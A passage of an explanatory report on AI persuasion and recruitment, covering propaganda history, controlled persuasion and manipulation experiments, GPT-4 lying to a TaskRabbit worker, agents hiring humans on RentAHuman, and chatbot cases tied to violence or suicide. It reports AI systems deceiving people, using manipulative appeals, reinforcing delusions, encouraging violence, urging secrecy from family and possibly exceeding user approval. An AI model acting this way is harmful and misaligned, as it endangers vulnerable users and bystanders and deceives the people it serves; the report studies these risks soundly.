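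Rwandans had few other sources of news, and RTLM spoke for people in power. The army, the militias and many local officials were already killing people or preparing to, so RTLM did not have to create an organisation. A broadcast could therefore draw listeners into the killing without changing what they thought of Tutsi. It told them that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish it, and each listener knew that his neighbours had heard the same thing. Yanagizawa's 2009 draft of the study models the broadcasts in roughly this way, as a public signal about how much a person stands to gain or lose from violence. A man who would never have attacked a neighbour alone might do so if he expected everyone else to join in.

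The AIDS story falls somewhere between these cases. There were competing accounts, but for the first few years scientists had no full explanation, and the people most inclined to believe the story had good reasons to distrust official denials.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few cases that researchers studied in different ways. Effects on votes are hard to compare with effects on murders, and researchers cannot run experiments on genocide. If the explanation is right, someone who wanted to cause mass death through propaganda would need a country where armed groups were already organised and few people could contradict the message. Such countries exist, and a campaign there could do far more damage than the American evidence suggests.

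### Doppelganger and the 2024 US election

Propagandists can also impersonate the trusted news organisations they compete with. A Russian campaign called Doppelganger built copies of familiar news websites and filled them with fake articles. Its aims included reducing support for Ukraine and influencing American voters. In September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, the Justice Department seized 32 web addresses the campaign had used and published a large set of documents about it. Investigators named the Russian companies involved and traced their instructions to the Kremlin.

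A few weeks later the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that it had received hacked files from inside the operation (Jurecic, Rid and Patja 2024). Rid, who studied the files, argued in Foreign Affairs that the people running Doppelganger had exaggerated its effects to the officials who paid for it, much as the Stasi had done with the AIDS story. Investigators learned a great deal about who ran the campaign and what they hoped to achieve, but did not show that it had changed any votes.

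Rid thinks the campaign was helped most by anxious coverage in the West, which its managers could present to Moscow as proof that it was working. This makes it hard for governments to decide whether to expose a fake news site. If they keep quiet, some readers will go on trusting it, but a public warning may bring it more attention than it could have attracted on its own.

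## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

Researchers who test chatbots on volunteers have a great advantage over people who study real propaganda, because they can decide who talks to the persuader. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk with a persuader and the rest to a control group, which might chat about a neutral topic instead. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, so the persuader probably caused a difference between their final ratings.

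The control group matters because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect lasts.

### From percentage points to people

A shift of 10 points on the scale is an average, so it does not show what percentage of people changed sides. In a study of 1,000 people, everyone might have moved by 10 points, or 200 might have moved by 50 points while the other 800 stayed where they were.

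Yes-or-no outcomes are easier to turn into numbers of people. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a 12.8-percentage-point rise in petition signing, which would mean about 128 extra signatures per thousand conversations. But a campaign first has to get people to talk. If it wrote to a million people and one in a hundred replied, the resulting 10,000 conversations would produce about 1,280 extra signatures, from 0.13 per cent of the people it wrote to. Even that figure assumes that people who answer a stranger's message are as easy to persuade as the experiment's paid participants.

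### Early results and conspiracy theories

Early AI persuaders were about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing intentions. The evidence is an analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, that pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by about 21 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since studied theories that are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

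These experiments had the AI argue for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories instead, and it could raise belief in them too. Debunking still produced very large changes in belief more often, and a later correction could undo the harm. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

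### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study, investigated why some chatbots persuade better than others. In conversations averaging nine minutes, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The most advanced models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained.

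Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive AI would therefore not need access to the most powerful model or permission from its developer.

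Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the best strategy, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

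Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy for the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when it was told to argue with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all the conditions they tested.

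Telling one model to make up information slightly increased its false claims but did not make it more persuasive, so this trade-off does not mean that lies work better than facts. Rand, who worked on the study, made the same point to Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The trade-off more likely arises because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation runs out of good ones.

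*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in its experiments. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. A manipulator who doesn't care about the truth therefore gains no persuasive advantage from lying, but lying doesn't seem to hurt the manipulator much in a single conversation.

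### Voters in three countries

Voters usually know which candidate they prefer, so elections should be a harder test of persuasion than policy questions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts usually do in experiments. Even shortly before the US election, chatbots that argued for the opposing candidate moved supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris towards that candidate. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

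This seems to conflict with the field experiments in which American campaigns had, on average, no effect on voters' choices in general elections. The experiments are hard to compare, because canvassers interrupt people who are busy with other things, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to hold the conversation. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This might have put them on guard, and it means the results don't depend on people mistaking a chatbot for a neutral adviser.

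The chatbots in these experiments also made false claims, more often for some candidates than for others. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI could spread such uneven inaccuracies even when told to be truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without anyone intending to.

### AI against people who are paid to win

Outperforming unmotivated volunteers would be weak evidence that an AI is persuasive, so in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both quiz takers and human persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the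 quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 were persuaders.

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. Claude's deception added about 15 percentage points to the error rate, and human deception added about 8. Claude was also slightly better than people at leading quiz takers to the right answer.

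Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by around a point with each further question, mainly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards (61 per cent of the time instead of 73), but rejecting a human's false argument made no clear difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, though it was better at misleading people. These results suggest that an AI handler could mislead someone quite well once, but that continuing to deceive the same person might be harder, especially if that person could check its claims.

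*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with much stronger persuaders than paid amateurs. It reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

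| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

During the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No individual human did reliably better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

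The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI still matched the coached debaters, who were among the best human debaters, but no longer surpassed them. The slower AI's results are probably more relevant to recruitment by text message, since a stranger who answered a short message with 300 words in under a second would look suspicious.

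When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The AI still had a larger effect than the humans, but by only 1.5 points.

In a separate experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A temporary effect can still matter, because the charity would have kept the money from the first decision, and a recruit needs to stay persuaded only long enough to carry out one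 act of sabotage.

### Does it help to know who you are talking to?

Many people worry that AI will study each person and find the argument that works on them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to show that it could. They had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), lists these as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

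When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people would come to agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human without those details. The increase in the number of people who agree more is proportionally smaller. If 30 people in 100 would have come to agree more after debating a person, about 44 in 100 would after debating GPT-4.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied 19 models and found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and that no method added more than one point. They gave models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and also trained some models on demographic and political details.

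The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the 81 per cent figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, corrects a calculation error and reports that it was not. Their best estimate is that personalisation raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a slight decrease to more than double. The earlier version of the study had only 150 debates in most of its conditions, too few to measure a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small effect and rule out a large one, at least for political arguments of this kind.

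Other studies also have mixed results on whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages on controversial political issues were not clearly better.

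Most of this research used facts such as age and party preference, which do little to explain why a particular person might take a serious risk. An intelligence officer would rather know about a gambling debt or a missed promotion. An AI agent that could read someone's email might discover such things, but the experiments on political persuasion don't show how much knowing them would help. Such details might help more in choosing whom to approach than in persuading them, as Working America's experiments with voters suggest.

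### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

The experiments described so far measured persuasion of any kind, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure manipulation. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. In the public policy task, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer risks.

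Some participants talked with an AI instructed to push them towards one option using specific manipulative techniques. Others talked with an AI that had the same hidden goal but was given no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. The experiments therefore compared the AI with one-sided written arguments, which makes its effects look smaller than they would against a neutral control group. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether Gemini manipulates better than a person.

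Depending on the subject, participants could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up some of their bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictional, but participants did not know that until the end.

The table shows the share of participants who did each thing, calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who started out against the option the AI or the cards favoured. "Became much surer" covers people who started out neutral or in favour.

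| Outcome | Cards only | AI with a hidden goal | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
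| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. It also got more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus. The differences in policy donations and requests for an adviser were small enough to be due to chance. In general, the AI changed what people thought more than what they did, even though the actions took little money or effort.

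The health results were much weaker. Only the AI with instructions to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards did, and the AI with just a hidden goal made people less likely to become surer of their view. This may be partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from other users, worked better than the policy and finance cards. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

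Another AI model checked Gemini's replies in the policy task for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only a hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying, because Gemini sometimes appealed to fear or guilt without being told to. Both figures are approximate, because the checking model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples but with human reviewers on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

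One AI gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but this made little difference to the results. In the policy task, 49 per cent of people switched sides with the more manipulative AI and 46 per cent with the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The instructions helped in some cases, such as getting people to switch sides in the health task, but not consistently. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those that blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources tended to be more successful. These are only correlations, and an AI might have turned to guilt because the conversation was already going badly.

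Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions and pay for supplements than British or American participants, yet fewer of them became more confident in their views on those subjects. Testing only Americans could therefore give a seriously wrong estimate of how people elsewhere would respond.

All the models in these experiments predate those released in autumn 2026. The newest ones tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the study of 19 models used none newer than spring 2025. Newer models may be more persuasive, but the gains from model size were modest, so persuasion may not have improved as fast as mathematics or programming. Developers can make a model less useful to a manipulator by training it to refuse, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories.

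### What the experiments leave out

All the participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Each of the eight strategies in the petition experiments raised signing by 16 to 24 percentage points, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the hard part is getting people to engage at all. People who recruit spies also have difficulty getting targets to engage.

The stakes were also far lower than in a crime, and the conversations rarely lasted more than 15 minutes. Real relationships with chatbots can last for months, which might build the kind of trust that human handlers rely on, or give people more chances to catch the AI in a lie.

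Participants usually heard only one side. In real life they could ask a friend, search the web or consult another chatbot. The finding that corrections reversed belief in conspiracy theories suggests that a second opinion would help. A recruiter would try to keep people from seeking one by asking for secrecy, but no experiment tested whether an AI could succeed at this.

The researchers also didn't ask any participants to hurt someone. Most people would presumably refuse, so the average effect of an AI on such a request might be close to zero. But individuals can differ greatly from the average. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude's advice on every question and others on only one in ten. We can't tell from a study of a few thousand volunteers, each with a pound to give away, how many of the most easily persuaded people would agree to do something terrible.

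## Have AI systems got people to act in the real world?

AI systems have hired people for small jobs, and a few people have prepared or committed violence after long conversations with chatbots. These cases happened outside persuasion experiments, and some involved acts no researcher could ask of a volunteer. But nobody controlled the conditions, so it is often unclear whether a person would have done the same without the AI, or whether a human was telling the AI what to do.

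### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In one test the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

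Testers gave the model a great deal of help in the episode that became famous as the time an AI hired a human and lied about what it was. They suggested TaskRabbit, provided the account and operated the website for the model, which could not use a browser. The lie does seem to have been the model's own idea, because when the testers asked it to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The job was quick and the worker risked very little by believing the excuse, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether a model could get someone to commit a crime.

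### A marketplace for AI agents

Agents can now use websites without a tester's help, and at least one marketplace was built for them to hire people. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs and hold payment in escrow until the work is done. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after launch.

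Software had submitted 99 of the listings (32.7 per cent) through programmatic channels, without using the ordinary web pages. Median pay across all listings was $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. Over 90 per cent of the jobs could be done remotely, so the site was less of a route into the physical world than its name suggests.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the listings they considered abusive into six kinds.

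| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with 500 places |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else for $60 an hour |
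| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes |

None of the six kinds involves violence or sabotage, and some of the listings look harmless. Seven of the 12 listings in the largest group came from one automated system and were requests for people to make phone calls like the one to the library. Another listing was a request for someone to bring a soft drink to a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same listing, in which an agent writes that "my human David" would like a cold Pepsi.

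The argument for counting such jobs is that workers see only their own task. Someone who confirms when a building closes can't tell whether the answer is for a map or a burglary, and could help with a crime unwittingly. One listing was more worrying on its face, because it asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. Still, abuse was not obviously more common than on sites where humans do the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that classed about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, as abusive. The 35 listings in the table are about 12 per cent of the total, although the two studies may not have defined abuse in the same way.

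Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, one of them a false positive. That leaves 51 listings counted as abusive, more than the 35 in the six categories, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference. The test was also easy, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings and counted two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had caught them. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially if posters learned to change their wording. But some posters were openly asking for bulk accounts with shared passwords, and the site seems to have done nothing to stop them.

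### How much hiring was there?

A programmatic listing may still have a human behind it, because people can write their own scripts or tell an agent exactly what to post. Some of the listings look automated. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the computer that posted the job, a mistake that a person checking the listing would probably have noticed. Some of the apparently human posters may also be agents, since an agent can use the ordinary web pages too. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a poster was an agent.

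Few of the jobs were finished. At the time of the study, 168 listings were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 9 partly filled and 37 completed. Many listings had room for several workers. Together they offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled 295 of them, about 2.4 per cent. Even the "completed" label may be unreliable, because 35 of those 37 listings showed no filled places. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. Some requesters may therefore be getting work without paying for it, though a single test can't show how many.

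The median listing on the site received 29 applications, and the one about passcodes received 79. A handler with money would probably have had plenty of people to choose from, at least for small jobs that could be done at home.

In December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from the 539,000 workers the site reported within two weeks of its launch. It gave no figure for completed jobs. Creating a profile takes little effort, so these numbers mainly show how many people were curious about working for an AI.

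Organising a group is harder than posting a job. In June 2025 Sage, a non-profit that runs public demonstrations of AI agents, had four agents write a story and try to share it with 100 people in person. Viewers could send the agents advice. The agents arranged a gathering in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. They probably came partly because AI had organised the event, an advantage an agent would lose if it had to hide that it was an AI.

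Human handlers have hired strangers online for arson. No similar case is known from RentAHuman, whose early listings were mostly for chores, promotion and petty fraud.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and the chatbot Sarai

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. (Krook's paper wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.) Over the previous three weeks, he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

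Some of Sarai's replies encouraged him. BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that when he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it answered "Absolutely I do." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Three days before the attempt, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it said this would be all right.

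The chatbot did not give him the idea, though. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the order of events. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians by British-led troops at Amritsar in 1919. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, before he joined Replika on 2 December. The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence, but had decided to kill the Queen before he became ill.

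It is harder to say how much the encouragement mattered. A psychiatrist who treated Chail thought his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to it, and AIPressRoom's *A Chatbot Encouraged Him to Kill the Queen. It’s Just the Beginning* reports that the judge agreed. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Krook makes a stronger claim, that the judge found the chatbot's words to be part of the reason for the crime. But Chail's vulnerability to encouragement doesn't show that he needed it to act, and he already had the weapon and the plan.

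Sarai also influenced Chail in the opposite direction, telling him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and given himself up. Hilliard accepted that he abandoned the plan for this reason. The chatbot's clearest effect on Chail's behaviour was therefore to stop him, although he also said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been a big part of his motivation. He received nine years in custody, followed by five years on extended licence, according to the law blog obiterj (2023).

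### Deaths in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on more recent cases comes mainly from lawsuits, which give the families' side of the story. The most relevant lawsuit concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that he began by using Google's chatbot Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with writing. His father's lawsuit alleges that within two months Gavalas regarded Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

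ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports further allegations that Gemini convinced Gavalas that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. In late September 2025 he went to the area around the airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck. O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges Gemini had sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. The truck never appeared, and Gavalas killed himself a few days later.

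Google said it was reviewing the claims, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. That doesn't contradict the family's account, because a chatbot can play a character for weeks and still give out a helpline number. If the allegations are true, Gemini gave Gavalas a mission and a reason to carry it out. Checking this would require the full conversations, because users can lead a chatbot into a story in small steps, and a few quotations in a legal complaint might not show who first mentioned the truck.

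Another lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Their claim is that it made an existing illness more dangerous, which it could have done without proposing the killing.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", but the killer had a second one. McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill* reports that about a dozen employees had suggested telling the police, and that the company's leaders decided the messages did not meet their criteria. The criticism of OpenAI is that it did not alert the police before the attack. Neither McHugh nor O'Brien reports that ChatGPT suggested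 or encouraged the attack.

| Case | Who raised the idea of violence | What the AI did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chail, 2021 | Chail, before he used the app | Encouraged him, but also told him to live | Court findings and chat logs |
| Gavalas, 2025 | Gemini, allegedly | Allegedly sent him on an armed mission | Lawsuit |
| Soelberg, 2025 | Unclear | Allegedly intensified his delusions | Lawsuit |
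| British Columbia, 2026 | Apparently the killer | Unclear | OpenAI's statements and press reports |

### How common are such cases?

Most of the known deaths linked to chatbots are suicides. McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026, about one a month. This is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. The number of deaths chatbots caused could be lower than 19, because some of these people might have died anyway, or higher, because other cases may never have become public. Relatives have to find the conversations and tell someone about them.

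People in a vulnerable state are much more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and almost none of them can have gone on to attack anyone. Political violence seems to be especially rare. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described Chail's path to violence as "seemingly unique".

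Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test of ten popular chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The testers posed as users interested in attacks such as school shootings, then asked practical questions about weapons and other matters. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted them, and nine did not reliably discourage them, according to the gun-rights website Bearing Arms (2026). One chatbot, DeepSeek, ended a conversation about rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

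Most of this was help for someone who already seemed to have a motive. A book can also provide such help. In 1993 James Perry followed at least 20 instructions from a manual for contract killers when he murdered three people in the United States, but he did it because the father of one victim had hired him. A few of the chatbots' replies went further by suggesting violence. Character.AI suggested beating up a US senator whom the tester wanted to punish. In a separate test, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy, and one chatbot suggested that he kill his parents (Psychiatric Times, 2025). These results concern the chatbots' propensity to make such suggestions. They don't show how often real users would follow them, because the testers had no intention of hurting anyone.

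### Was there a plan behind the conversations?

A human handler chooses people for what they can do, gives them tasks that serve a goal, checks the results and changes approach if something goes wrong. None of the violent cases shows a chatbot doing this. The users started the conversations, usually for company or everyday help, and the chatbots did not select them for their access or skills.

Sarai's advice was also too inconsistent to serve a plan. The chatbot mostly gave Chail whatever answer kept the conversation friendly. When he said, the day before the attempt, that he would die the next day, Sarai told him it would never let that happen, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

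The Gavalas case comes closest, because the alleged aim was to free Gemini. But the mission made no sense as a way to do that, because Gemini runs in Google's data centres and Gavalas was looking for a humanoid robot near an airport. A system really trying to escape would have had more use for someone with access to Google's computers. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot kept adding to a story that its user had come to believe. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and to continue in the style of the conversation. No one can prove from the logs that a model had no hidden aim, but nothing reported about these cases needs a hidden aim to explain it.

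The conversations were still unsafe. If the lawsuit is right, an armed man was waiting for a truck, and if a real one had come, its driver could have died because of a fictional story.

The hiring cases involve more planning but much less harm. GPT-4 used the TaskRabbit worker to pursue a goal, but the testers had set that goal and suggested the method. On RentAHuman, a coding assistant seems to have posted parts of its work as jobs for humans, possibly without its user's knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as suggestive evidence that an agent went beyond what its user had approved, but they can't rule out that a person was directing it. No public case shows an AI choosing a harmful goal of its own and recruiting someone to achieve it.

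The lack of such a case is stronger evidence about violence than about small paid jobs. Investigators usually search a killer's phone and computer, so they would have a good chance of finding an AI's instructions, but nobody is likely to investigate why a stranger paid someone $10 for a photograph.

### Attachment, delusion and obedience

Some people do become attached enough to a chatbot to risk their lives. Chail expected the guards to kill him. Gavalas, if his father's account is correct, went out armed to rescue what he thought was his wife. Neither needed payment. But both men were in a poor position to help an AI carry out a difficult plan. Chail was lonely and psychotic, and Gavalas was going through a divorce and allegedly losing touch with reality. McHugh reports that psychosis has also occurred after days of prolonged chatbot use in people with no history of depression or suicidal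 thoughts, so a clean medical record may not be much protection. Still, a person in that state is hard to direct. Chail, for example, changed his mind at the last moment because of something the chatbot had said two weeks earlier.

Several of these people asked the chatbot whether they were losing touch with reality. Chail asked Sarai whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it didn't think so. He also asked whether it loved him only because of its programming. It first said it was a robot "through and through" and the next day told him that their love was real. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother in Alabama, allegedly told ChatGPT that she had been in hospital for her mental health and was worried that she was delusional. According to her family's lawsuit, it continued to support her belief that she was a prophet, and she later died after walking into traffic. A chatbot that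 has helped to build a false belief is a poor judge of it, whereas a friend or doctor might have noticed that something was wrong.

A chatbot may also discourage people from turning to someone else. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI. McHugh describes messages in which ChatGPT told Raine that it had seen everything about him, while his brother had met only the version Raine let him see. Raine wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his parents might find it and stop him. ChatGPT told him not to leave it, and he didn't. Human recruiters also ask for secrecy, and this case suggests that some people would keep a secret if an AI asked them to. It doesn't show that ChatGPT was trying to cut Raine off from his family for a purpose of its own.

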